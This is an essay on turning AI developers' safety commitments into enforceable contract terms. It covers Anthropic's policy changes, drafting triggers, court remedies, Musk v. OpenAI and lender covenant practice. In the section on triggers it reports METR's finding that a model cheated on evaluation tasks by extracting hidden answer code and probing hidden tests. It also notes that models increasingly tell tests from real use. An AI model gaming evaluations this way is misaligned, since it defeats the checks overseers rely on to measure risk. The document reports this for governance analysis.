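# Writing AI safety commitments into contracts with investors, lenders, customers and governments

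## How a safety promise becomes a contract term

Companies that train the most capable AI models publish documents, usually called safety frameworks, that set out which tests they will run on a new model and which safeguards they will add as its capabilities grow. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most of this risk management is still voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law.

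A developer can also write a safety promise into a contract with an investor, bank, supplier of computing power, business customer or government. The other party, called the counterparty, then has a right to hold the developer to it. In loan and investment agreements, lawyers use the word covenant for a promise to do, avoid or maintain something while the agreement runs. Lenders normally use covenants to protect their own money. A safety covenant would mostly protect people outside the contract, and it is uncertain whether a counterparty that profits from the developer would enforce one for their sake.

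### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company initially committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, still contained a version of this pledge. The company would pause training if a model in training matched or exceeded one that required its stricter security standard, and would not resume until the company met that standard. It would also withdraw a model already on the market if interim measures could not contain the risk.

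Version 3.0 replaced these rules on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them.

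Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement: it was unsure from its tests whether models had crossed the thresholds, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company could hardly meet the requirements at the higher levels. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", a remark that Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeated.

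The change may have been right. The staff member who led the rewrite argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that rigid commitments can bind a company to things that turn out to be bad for safety, pull its safety staff away from more important work, and tempt people to meet the letter of a rule while ignoring its purpose. The author also points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. A footnote in version 2.2 already allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

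For a comparison with contracts, the procedure for changing the policy matters more than the merits of the changes. Under both versions, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated employee, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an external body. This consultation does not give the Trust a veto. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, but the policy gave them no right to object.

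Anthropic's log lists four further versions since then, up to 8 July 2026, and three of them reworded or revised a capability threshold. Some changes added oversight. Version 3.2, for example, gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But Anthropic makes the changes to its own promise, whether they strengthen or weaken it.

### What a contract changes

A contract gives a second party the right to what the developer promised, and a legal remedy if the developer breaks that promise. If Anthropic had made its 2025 pledge to a bank in a loan agreement, it could still have rewritten its policy in February 2026, but it would have needed the bank's consent to drop the pledge from the loan. Without that consent, it would have risked a breach the next time the pledge called for a pause.

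A safety promise is harder for the developer to change alone once it is in a contract, but the two parties can still change it together. They can renegotiate the term, or the counterparty can grant a waiver, which is an agreement not to act on a breach. Neither step has to be disclosed unless the contract or the law requires it. Anthropic publishes each new version of its policy with a record of the changes, whereas an amendment to a private loan may never be published. A promise in a contract may therefore be easier to change without the public noticing.

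Giving a counterparty the power to consent to changes partly answers the objection to rigid commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls for making it "hard to change good policies for bad reasons" without making every change hard. A counterparty could agree to changes that improve a policy and refuse those that weaken it, but it would need enough technical knowledge to tell them apart and a reason to care.

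### The parts of an enforceable term

Suppose a developer signs a promise not to release a model that crosses a named cyber threshold until an outside evaluator confirms that the listed safeguards work. The threshold might describe a level of skill at breaking into well-defended computer systems. A court or an arbitrator could do little to enforce this promise until the parties had settled six things. The table lists them beside the nearest equivalents in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

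| Part of the term | The example | Anthropic's version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | No release before confirmation | Delay "as needed", in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
| Trigger | The model crosses the named cyber threshold | Anthropic finds that a scenario applies |
| Evidence | Tests and access that the contract lists | Anthropic's own Risk Reports, with outside review in certain cases |
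| Who decides | The outside evaluator | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and the Trust |
| Remedy | Whatever the contract and the courts allow the counterparty | Internal investigation and corrective action |
| Who may waive | The counterparty | The board can change the policy after it consults the Trust |

Each row contains terms that the contract would have to define. "Release" could mean only a public launch, or it could include a preview for selected customers and use inside the company. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover internal models that pose significant additional risks, including any that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research, so at least one developer accepts that a model can be dangerous before it launches. A contract that defined release as public sale would not cover the period before launch.

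"Safeguards work" is no easier to define. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required testers to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help from the model consistently. It deliberately left open how many hours the testers should spend, what access they should have and what result would count as a pass. A company can use its own judgement to settle these questions under its own policy, but a contract needs to answer them in writing in case the parties end up in a dispute.

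The evidence part has to cover what the evaluator may see and whom it may tell. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR says that both sides informally understood this review to be for confidential material, and that it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. If the evaluator in the example worked on those terms, the developer could stop it from telling the counterparty that the safeguards had failed. The contract should therefore give the evaluator an express right to report its finding to the counterparty, in confidence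 if necessary.

Somebody also has to choose the evaluator, and Anthropic's criteria for its own outside reviewers are a usable starting point: relevant expertise, no financial interest in the company, and income that does not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar firms. Anthropic asks its reviewers to comment within 30 days. A contract would also need a deadline, and a rule for what happens if the evaluator has not answered by the planned release date.

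The last two rows, remedy and waiver, determine whether the promise has any force. Some power to waive is necessary. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It said that the delay had produced better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months. Under a contract, the delay would have been a breach, and a reasonable counterparty would have waived it. The contract needs to allow that sort of leniency without allowing the counterparty to waive the safeguards themselves. The parties could, for instance, let the counterparty extend deadlines on its own but require the evaluator's agreement for anything more.

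### Why the trigger is hard to write

Financial covenants often use figures from a company's accounts, such as the ratio of its debt to its earnings, but there are no equivalent accounts for AI capability. One of the best-known measures is METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a suite of more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a full day.

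GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR's usual method counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

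If a contract forbade release above 24 hours, the developer could release the model under the first figure but not under the other two, and 24 hours lies inside both confidence intervals. These were software tasks, and a cyber threshold would use different tasks, but the same problem would arise with any test that a model can exploit.

The parties could fix the scoring rule in advance, but METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also influence how often a model cheats, so the contract would have to fix those too. A worse problem is that the standard rule counts cheating as failure, so a model that cheats more gets a lower score, and a low score allows release. This is perverse for a cyber threshold, because finding a way around the intended path is close to the skill the parties want to measure.

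METR still concluded, from other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This is an argument for naming a decision-maker in the contract instead of a number. The drawbacks are that the losing side can attack the judgement as subjective, and that the evaluator may depend on data from the company it is judging.

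Anthropic had similar trouble with its own thresholds, which it found "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not establish that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the study ended. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability may go undetected before release.

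One solution is to reverse the burden of proof. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. A contract could similarly bar release unless the evaluator rules the capability out. This protects the public better when evidence is poor, but it lets doubt alone stop a product. Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards for this kind of reason in May 2025, and *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported more than nine months later that there was still no compelling evidence of high risk. Few developers would let a lender or customer block a release on doubt alone without getting much in return.

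Triggers are harder to dispute when they rest on plain facts such as dates. Version 2.2, for example, required a new assessment once six months of improvements to a model had accumulated. But elapsed time is a poor guide to danger, so this kind of trigger suits a duty to test better than a ban on release. The example term probably needs to use a date or event to oblige the developer to submit the model, and then let the evaluator decide whether it may be released.

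### Who could hold the right

Investors can withhold capital from an AI developer, and lenders can withhold credit or demand repayment. Suppliers of computing power can cut off the machines the developer uses to train and run its models. Business customers can stop buying from it, and governments can refuse to buy its AI services or award it grants.

How useful these powers are depends on timing. An investor that has paid in full has no instalment left to withhold, while a customer that pays monthly or a supplier that provides machines every day keeps its leverage for as long as the relationship lasts. The example term would take a different form in each contract. The lender would treat a forbidden release as a default, the supplier could suspend service, and the customer could leave. The main reason to doubt that they would use these powers is that all of them would lose business by doing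 so.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer currently reviews major contracts for consistency with the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company can rewrite. A safety covenant would reverse this relationship by making the policy subject to limits set in a contract.

### Published proposals

Few people have proposed such terms directly. An early contract-based idea is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and others put forward in 2020. An AI company would bind itself in advance to give away a substantial share of its profits if they became extraordinarily large. The clause is meant to spread the gains from AI and would not stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model. Its structure is still relevant, because the company signs while the event is remote and the promise costs it little. Its trigger is much easier to write than a safety trigger, since accountants can audit profits.

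Even so, a lawyer who examined the Windfall Clause had doubts about whether it could be enforced. *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause* introduced a series on whether the clause could work in common-law countries. The instalment on English law, *England & Wales & Windfalls*, warned that the agreement could be unenforceable in practice for lack of an adequate remedy. A separate post, *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, addressed the same issue before the clause had been widely adopted.

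The trouble with capability triggers is an example of a more general difficulty, which the report *Stable Agreements* discusses. The prospect of radical change from advanced AI is the reason to make agreements early, but it also makes them hard to write, because the parties can't easily predict what conditions they will face.

In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) propose insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence as ways to make AI risk a financial matter for companies. They do not present the list as exhaustive or claim that market forces alone can protect society. Of the four, due diligence comes closest to a covenant, but an investor normally carries it out before investing, while a covenant binds the developer afterwards.

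A full published proposal for safety covenants in loans to AI developers is hard to find and may not exist. So little has been written directly on the subject that most of the useful evidence has to come from contracts written for other purposes.

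## What a court would order after a breach, and who could ask for it

Suppose the developer in the example made its promise to a bank as part of a $2 billion loan, then released the model without the evaluator's confirmation. The model has not hurt anyone, and the developer still pays its interest on time. The bank could sue for breach of contract. In the United States, mostly state law would apply. It varies between states, but many judges draw on the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and academics. English law uses similar principles, with some differences that matter here.

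### Proving the breach

The bank would have to prove that the promise was definite enough to enforce and that the developer broke it. To recover more than a token sum, it would also have to prove a loss. The Restatement treats a term as definite enough if a court can use it to decide whether there was a breach and what the remedy should be. The example term easily meets this standard because a judge can determine whether the evaluator confirmed the safeguards before the release, even without understanding the tests.

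A promise to take "reasonable safety measures" would probably be definite enough too, because judges decide what is reasonable in many kinds of disputes. English courts have enforced promises at least as loose. Blackpool Airport had promised to use its best endeavours to promote the low-cost airline Jet2's services. In 2012 the Court of Appeal held that this required the airport to handle flights outside its normal opening hours, even at a loss, although the contract did not mention opening hours.

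A breach of a "reasonable" standard is hard to prove. Each side would hire experts to compare the developer with other AI companies, since common practice is the usual guide. If no competitor waits for an outside evaluator, not waiting looks reasonable. A court can find that a whole industry is too lax, as an American appeals court did in 1932 when it held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, but the bank would have to persuade the court to do so. The dispute would take months or years, and the model would probably stay on the market in the meantime. With the named test, the bank could prove the breach from a few dated documents.

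### Damages for the bank's own loss

Damages for breach of contract are meant to put the claimant where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. In the example, the bank is already there because it is still receiving its interest. A court would declare that the developer had broken the contract and award nominal damages, perhaps a single dollar.

Serious harm to the public would do little to change this. If criminals used the model to shut down a hospital, the hospital and its patients would suffer the loss, and the bank could not claim it for them. The bank would lose money of its own only if lawsuits or lost business left the developer unable to repay the loan, and a developer in that condition could pay little in damages. The bank would also have to show that the loss was foreseeable when the parties signed, and prove its size with reasonable certainty.

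If the model damaged a business customer's own systems, the customer would have a loss to claim, although vendor contracts usually cap the damages. An investor could point to a fall in the value of its shares, but the company would pay any damages out of the assets that give those shares their value.

In rare cases courts take away the profit from a breach instead of compensating the other party's loss. The best-known examples resemble the safety covenant. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to submit his writing to the agency before publication, but he published a book about Vietnam without doing so. In 1980 the US Supreme Court gave the government his earnings from the book, although the government did not claim that it contained secrets. The House of Lords made a similar order in 2000 against George Blake, a British intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union and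 later published his memoirs. Both courts relied heavily on the special position of an intelligence officer, which a commercial borrower does not share, and the House of Lords called the remedy exceptional. The bank could ask for the developer's profits from the early release, but it could not count on getting them.

### A sum fixed in advance

The parties could respond by fixing in the contract the sum owed for a breach, which lawyers call liquidated damages. Suppose the developer agreed to pay the bank $500 million for any release without confirmation. Courts in both countries refuse to enforce such a sum if it is a penalty, but they define a penalty differently.

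Under the Restatement, the agreed sum must be reasonable in light of the anticipated or actual loss and the difficulty of proving loss. The actual loss so far is zero. The anticipated loss depends on how much the parties expected a forbidden release to endanger the loan. If they expected it to raise the chance of losing the full $2 billion by 5 percentage points, the anticipated loss was $100 million, a fifth of the agreed sum. An anticipated loss of $500 million would require a 25-point increase, which few lenders could show. The bank could also count harm to its reputation, but not harm to the public, and could argue that its losses are hard to measure. An American court would therefore probably strike the clause down. The bank's chances are better in California, where such clauses in business contracts are valid by statute unless the party challenging one proves that it was unreasonable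 when the contract was signed.

Damages are especially hard to set for a breach of procedure that causes no loss. In *Priebe & Sons v. United States* (1947), a supplier of dried eggs missed a deadline for inspection but had the eggs ready when the government asked for them. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the fixed deduction for the missed deadline, because that failure alone could not have harmed the government. A developer that broke a procedural commitment would make the same argument if its model later passed every test.

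The English test for penalty clauses comes from *Cavendish v Makdessi*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2015. Talal El Makdessi had sold control of an advertising group and promised not to compete with it. When he broke the promise, he stood to lose payments worth up to $44 million and could be made to sell his remaining shares at a reduced price. The court upheld both terms. It ruled that a clause is a penalty only if it imposes a burden on the party in breach that is out of all proportion to the other party's legitimate interest in performance. This interest can go beyond compensation. In a companion case, the court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park because the charge kept spaces free for shoppers, even though the overstay had cost the operator nothing.

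So an English judge would ask why the bank cares about the release, as well as what it lost. The bank could point to its loan, its reputation and any public commitments about what it finances. Courts also presume that well-advised companies of similar bargaining power know what is proportionate. The $500 million sum is more likely to be upheld in England, though a quarter of the loan is a lot to pay for a release that was, say, two days early. A sum that rises with the seriousness of the breach would be easier to defend in either country.

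The parties could try to avoid the rule by making the money a price instead of a payment for breach. For instance, the contract could permit an unconfirmed release if the developer pays a fee. Courts look at the substance of such terms, but they enforce genuine options. The drawback for safety is that the developer would then have a right to release the dangerous model, and would pay the fee if the model was valuable enough.

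### Ordering the developer to stop

The bank was promised a delay, and damages paid after the release would be a poor substitute. The bank would do better to ask for an injunction, a court order that forbids the release or requires the developer to withdraw the model. An order to do what the contract promised is called specific performance. American courts do not grant either automatically. The claimant must usually show that it faces irreparable harm, that money would not be an adequate remedy, that the balance of hardship favours it and that the order would not harm the public interest. For an order before trial, it must also show that it is likely to win.

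The bank's lack of financial loss helps to show that damages are inadequate, but it may also lead a judge to conclude that the bank faces no harm at all. Courts in some states, notably Delaware, give weight to a clause in which the developer agrees in advance that a breach would cause irreparable harm, while courts in other states give it less. The public interest should favour the bank if the model is dangerous, though the developer would stress what the public gains from it.

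English courts are much more willing to enforce a promise not to do something than to order a company to carry on an activity. Under a nineteenth-century rule, they normally grant a final injunction against the breach of an express prohibition without weighing how much harm the breach does. But in 1997 the House of Lords refused to make the supermarket chain Safeway keep a loss-making store open until its lease ended, partly because the court might have had to supervise the business for years. A developer's promise to maintain a safety team of a certain size would face the same objection, whereas courts can police a promise such as "do not release before confirmation".

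A company can complete a change before a lawsuit challenging it reaches trial. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and sued it in 2024 for abandoning its non-profit structure, asked a federal court in California to block its conversion into a for-profit business until the trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she wrote that it remained "a toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, so he had not shown that he was likely to win. She offered a quick trial because of the public interest. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, and the trial began in April 2026.

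A bank with a clear written term would be in a stronger position than Musk, and American courts can issue temporary orders within days. But the bank would have to learn of the release in advance. If the developer has already published the model's weights, the numerical values needed to run it, a court can't recall the copies. The bank would also have to promise to compensate the developer if the court later decided that the injunction was wrong. American courts usually require a bond, and English courts an undertaking to pay. If the injunction delays a product that would earn millions of dollars a day, the bank takes on a large financial risk to protect people who are not its customers.

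### Remedies without a court

Some remedies don't require a judge. The contract can let the counterparty terminate after a serious breach, or suspend its own performance until the developer complies, as a federal agency might do with its purchases. These steps are fast, and the developer has to go to court if it objects. But a counterparty that suspends without good grounds breaches the contract itself and may owe damages. The evaluator's written finding helps here too, because it gives the counterparty firm grounds to rely on.

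In an escrow arrangement, a neutral agent holds money and pays it out when a specified event occurs. An investor could place the last $500 million of its investment in escrow until the evaluator confirms the safeguards. This is easier to defend than liquidated damages of the same amount, because the developer loses only money it has not yet earned. But escrow has no effect once the agent has paid, so it suits a commitment about a single model better than a continuing promise.

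The parties can also agree to arbitration, in which they choose private judges who may know more about AI than a court does. Many arbitration rules provide for an emergency arbitrator within days, and courts in more than 170 countries enforce final awards under a 1958 treaty, the New York Convention. Arbitrators still apply contract law, so it would still be a problem that the bank had suffered no loss. They also usually hear cases in private, so a developer could break a safety promise and settle the claim without ever having to tell the public.

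### False claims to the government

The US government has an additional remedy under the False Claims Act, which applies to anyone who knowingly asks it for money on false grounds or makes a false statement that matters to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Breaking a promise is not enough on its own. But if a developer sends a federal agency invoices that certify the evaluator's approval when there was none, each invoice could be a false claim.

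Private citizens can bring these cases on the government's behalf and keep between 15 and 30% of the proceeds if they win, so an employee who knows that a safety certificate is false has a financial reason to report it. In 2022, for example, the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former employee's allegation that it had misrepresented its compliance with federal cybersecurity requirements. The claim did not require anyone to have been injured, and a claim over a false safety certificate might not either.

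In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a false statement must be material to the government's decision to pay for a suit under the False Claims Act to succeed. An agency's continued payment after it learns of a breach is strong evidence that the breach was not material. An agency that is lenient with its AI supplier would therefore weaken the whistleblower's case as well as its own. A federal judge in Florida also ruled in 2024 that the Constitution does not allow private citizens to bring these suits, and the government appealed. England has no comparable statute.

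### Can the public enforce the promise?

The people most at risk from the release, such as the owners of computers the model could attack, did not sign the loan agreement. Normally only the parties to a contract can sue to enforce it. The main exception is a third-party beneficiary, an outsider who can enforce a contract because the parties made it for that person's benefit. California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that an outsider who would benefit from a contract can enforce it only if providing that benefit was a motivating purpose of the contract, and if the lawsuit fits the contract's aims and what the parties could reasonably expect.

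A safety covenant might meet the first of these conditions, because its purpose is to protect outsiders. The second would be hard to meet if the contract had no term on whether outsiders could sue, because neither a bank nor a developer would expect millions of strangers to be able to enforce a loan agreement.

Workers at Wal-Mart's suppliers in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua met this sort of obstacle in *Doe v. Wal-Mart*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2009. The supply contracts included a code of conduct on pay, working hours, forced labour and child labour, and allowed Wal-Mart to inspect the factories. The workers claimed that Wal-Mart had promised to monitor the suppliers and had failed to do so. The court held that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect but had not promised anyone that it would use it, so the workers had no promise to enforce. The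 decision concerned Wal-Mart's duties as the customer, so it did not settle whether workers could sue a supplier for breaking the code. By the same reasoning, a bank or customer with a right to audit an AI developer does not owe the public an audit unless the contract obliges it to carry one out.

*Astra USA v. Santa Clara County*, a 2011 US Supreme Court decision, made some government contracts harder for outsiders to enforce. Drug makers had signed agreements with the federal health department that limited the prices they could charge clinics serving poor patients. The county, which ran such clinics, sued several companies for overcharging. The agreements were clearly meant to benefit clinics like the county's, but they were standard forms that repeated duties already in a statute, and Congress had not given clinics a right to sue under that statute. The court held that the clinics therefore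 could not sue under the agreements either. If a government contract only restates an AI safety law, outsiders will probably be unable to enforce it unless the law itself lets them. They have a better chance of enforcing a term that the parties negotiated separately.

In both countries the parties can deal with this problem by stating who may enforce the promise. An English statute of 1999 lets an outsider sue if the contract says so and identifies the outsider by name, class or description. Commercial contracts in England often exclude the statute to prevent such suits. A developer is unlikely to let the whole public sue, but it might accept one named body, such as a safety non-profit or an independent trustee. The clause would need to give that body access to the evaluator's findings, let it seek an injunction, and direct any fixed payment to a public fund.

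The clause should also require the outside body's consent to any waiver. Otherwise the bank and the developer could agree to drop the promise, at least until the body had accepted or relied on it. The drafters should choose the forum carefully, because American federal courts hear only claimants who have suffered a concrete harm of their own. A non-profit may not have suffered one, and might have to sue in a state court or go to arbitration instead.

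### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk's case against OpenAI tested whether a person who funded an AI developer can hold it to its founding promises. He gave about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, and claimed he did so on condition that OpenAI stay open source and non-profit. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he asked the court to make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to its non-profit arm, remove two of its leaders and undo the restructuring.

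No court ruled on whether there was a contract. Musk had alleged an implied contract, which a judge infers from what people said and did. The order of 15 January 2026 in FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman* records that in October 2025 the judge required him to choose between this claim and unjust enrichment, a claim for the return of a benefit that the defendant cannot fairly keep. He chose unjust enrichment. In the same order, the judge dismissed his claim that Microsoft had interfered with the contract, because it depended on the contract claim he had dropped.

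The charitable-trust claim got further. A gift creates such a trust if the donor gives it for a specific charitable purpose, which the recipient must respect. OpenAI argued that a donor has no right to enforce one. Until 1964 only the attorney general could do so in California, but Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk could sue as the person who had created the alleged trust, even though his money had passed through intermediaries. She left for trial the question of whether he had attached any conditions. Much of the evidence was informal, such as a 2017 email in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" The ruling is encouraging for funders who care about safety, but it covers gifts, so a bank or investor would still depend on its contract.

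On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury found that both the charitable-trust claim and the unjust-enrichment claim were filed too late, and the judge accepted its finding. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* gives the time limit as three years, and the January order had set two years for unjust enrichment. Musk had filed the case in August 2024, and Gold and Delouya report that the jury found he knew of the conduct as early as 2021. Under the verdict form, jurors were to skip the remaining questions if the claims were late, so they never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

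A signed covenant would have given Musk longer to sue. California allows four years for written contracts, and New York and England allow six. But Musk also argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he had not seen the full extent until 2023. A developer could weaken its safeguards in the same way. A lender could guard against this by requiring a signed certificate of compliance every year, because each false certificate would be a new breach with its own time limit.

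Musk founded a rival company, xAI, in 2023, and OpenAI's lawyer called his lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Whether or not that was true, Musk had reasons to sue that a bank would not have, and enough money to take the case to trial.

Musk has announced an appeal, but he could not normally bring one yet because antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims are still before the trial court. On 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account of the case up to 10 August 2026, reports that the judge had not granted one, that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal, and that in July the judge had appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that she suggested an appeal might be difficult. It would have to overcome a factual finding about what Musk knew and when, and appeal courts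 seldom overturn such findings.

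## What lenders do when a borrower breaks a covenant

Lenders seldom sue over a broken covenant. They usually leave the loan in place and ask for something in return, such as a fee, a higher interest rate or tighter limits on the company's spending. Economists have been able to study thousands of these breaches because companies listed in the United States must report important loan agreements, and material breaches of them, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Almost all of these covenants are financial, but the records show how a counterparty uses the power a contract gives it over a company.

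### Why a breach gives the lender power

A five-year loan agreement cannot specify the right choice for every decision the company will face, so economists call it an incomplete contract. In 1992 Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed how the parties could agree in advance on who will decide, rather than on what the decision will be. In their model, the investor cares only about money, while the entrepreneur who runs the company also values other things, such as staying in charge. The entrepreneur's choices tend to suit both of them when the company does well, but when it does badly, the entrepreneur may keep a project alive that the investor would close. A court could not tell whether a project was hopeless, so a clause requiring hopeless projects to be closed would be of little use. The parties can instead name a signal that a court can check, such as a fall in earnings, and agree that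 control passes to the investor when it appears.

*Covenant Violations and Dynamic Loan Contracting* (Freudenberg, Imbierowicz and colleagues, 2017) compares a covenant in a bank loan to a tripwire. A borrower that breaks a covenant keeps its managers and board, but the breach is usually an event of default, which lets the lender demand immediate repayment of the whole loan (known as acceleration). Few companies could repay at once, so most have to negotiate.

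A covenant can raise a false alarm about a healthy company or fail to flag one in trouble. Luneva (2025), in *Explaining Debt Covenant Amendments*, fitted a model to American loan contracts to estimate how common these errors are. If covenants never raised a false alarm, they would miss about 31% of the cases in which the lender ought to take control. She estimates that giving control to the wrong party costs $136.4 million on average, or 7.4% of the company's market value, while amending a covenant costs about $4 million. These are model estimates, but a gap that large would explain why companies and lenders renegotiate so readily. The model defines the right party as the one whose control produces the most value for the company and its lender together, and it does not count harm to anyone else.

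### From the breach to the waiver

Suppose a manufacturer has borrowed $400 million from a group of banks and has promised that its debt will not exceed four times its annual earnings. Last year it earned $110 million, so its ratio was about 3.6. This year its earnings fall to $80 million, so the ratio is 5. To comply, the company would have to repay $80 million of the loan at once.

The banks learn of the breach from the company, which sends them its accounts every quarter with a certificate, signed by a finance officer, that shows the ratio. *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2009) explains that a breach gives lenders the same rights as a missed payment. So although the company has not missed a payment, the banks can demand repayment of the $400 million and refuse to lend any more.

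The banks' lawyers then usually send a letter that reserves the banks' rights. It states that the banks know of the breach and have not forgiven it, even if they go on accepting interest. Without the letter, the company could later argue that the banks had accepted the breach by doing nothing. The letter does not commit the banks to any action, so it gives both sides time to talk.

If the banks accelerated the loan, the company would probably go bankrupt. Its assets might sell for $300 million, and the banks would lose $100 million. The banks are better off granting a waiver and charging a fee of 0.25%, or $1 million. They also raise the interest rate by half a percentage point, which costs the company another $2 million a year. The waiver covers only this breach, and the company would break the same limit again next quarter, so the parties also amend the covenant to allow a ratio of 5.5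 for a year. In exchange, the company agrees to stop paying dividends and to halve its capital spending.

If the loan has two years left, the company pays the banks $5 million for the waiver. The loan is also safer than it was on the day of the breach, because the company will keep more of its cash.

Digital Generation Systems, which delivered advertisements to broadcasters, broke a limit on its debt in September 2005 and received a waiver in November. According to Nini and colleagues, who treat the case as typical, the lenders cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million, raised its interest rate by one percentage point, tightened the limits on dividends and halved its permitted capital spending. They also began to check that spending every quarter instead of every year. The company's quarterly report described the smaller credit line, but most of the other terms appeared only in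 the attached loan documents. The company had strong cash flows the following year.

Lenders can also influence who runs the company. When the doughnut chain Krispy Kreme broke a covenant, its concessions included replacing its chief executive with a turnaround specialist. A lender that interferes directly in management can become liable to shareholders, so lenders tend to offer advice and let the company work out what would make the next waiver more likely.

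### How often lenders let a breach pass

Most changes to loans are unrelated to a breach. Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, took a random sample of 1,000 loan agreements that American public companies signed between 1996 and 2005, and searched later SEC filings for the first change to the amount, interest rate or maturity. The parties renegotiated over 90% of the loans of more than a year before the loans fell due. Fewer than 18% of the renegotiations had any link to a broken covenant or a missed payment.

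*The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting* (Roberts 2014) followed 501 loans to 114 companies through their whole lives. It counted 1,773 renegotiations, including changes to covenants, or an average of 3.5 per loan. Loans that were renegotiated at all typically changed almost five times, or about every nine months. Nearly half of the renegotiations altered only the covenants, often because the borrower wanted to do something the contract did not allow, such as take on more debt. Fewer than 28% of all renegotiations occurred within a year of a breach or in anticipation of one, but more than 75% of breaches led to a renegotiation.

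It is harder to find out how often lenders waive a breach and ask for nothing. For *Bank Lines of Credit as Contingent Liquidity* (2014), Acharya, Almeida and colleagues searched the annual reports of listed American companies from 2002 to 2011 and found 2,288 breaches of covenants on credit lines. Banks fully waived about 17% of them. They changed the covenants in 42% of cases, raised the interest rate in 23% and cancelled all or part of the credit line in 18%, and sometimes did more than one of these. The researchers could not classify another 27%, some of which were still under negotiation. Even if all of those ended in full waivers, the share fully waived would be about 44%.

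In an older study, Roberts and Sufi counted 63% of breaches as waived. Acharya and colleagues explain that this count covered all kinds of debt, ended before the financial crisis and treated a breach as waived unless the lender raised the rate, cut the credit or took more collateral. A lender that only tightened the covenants would therefore have been counted as waiving the breach.

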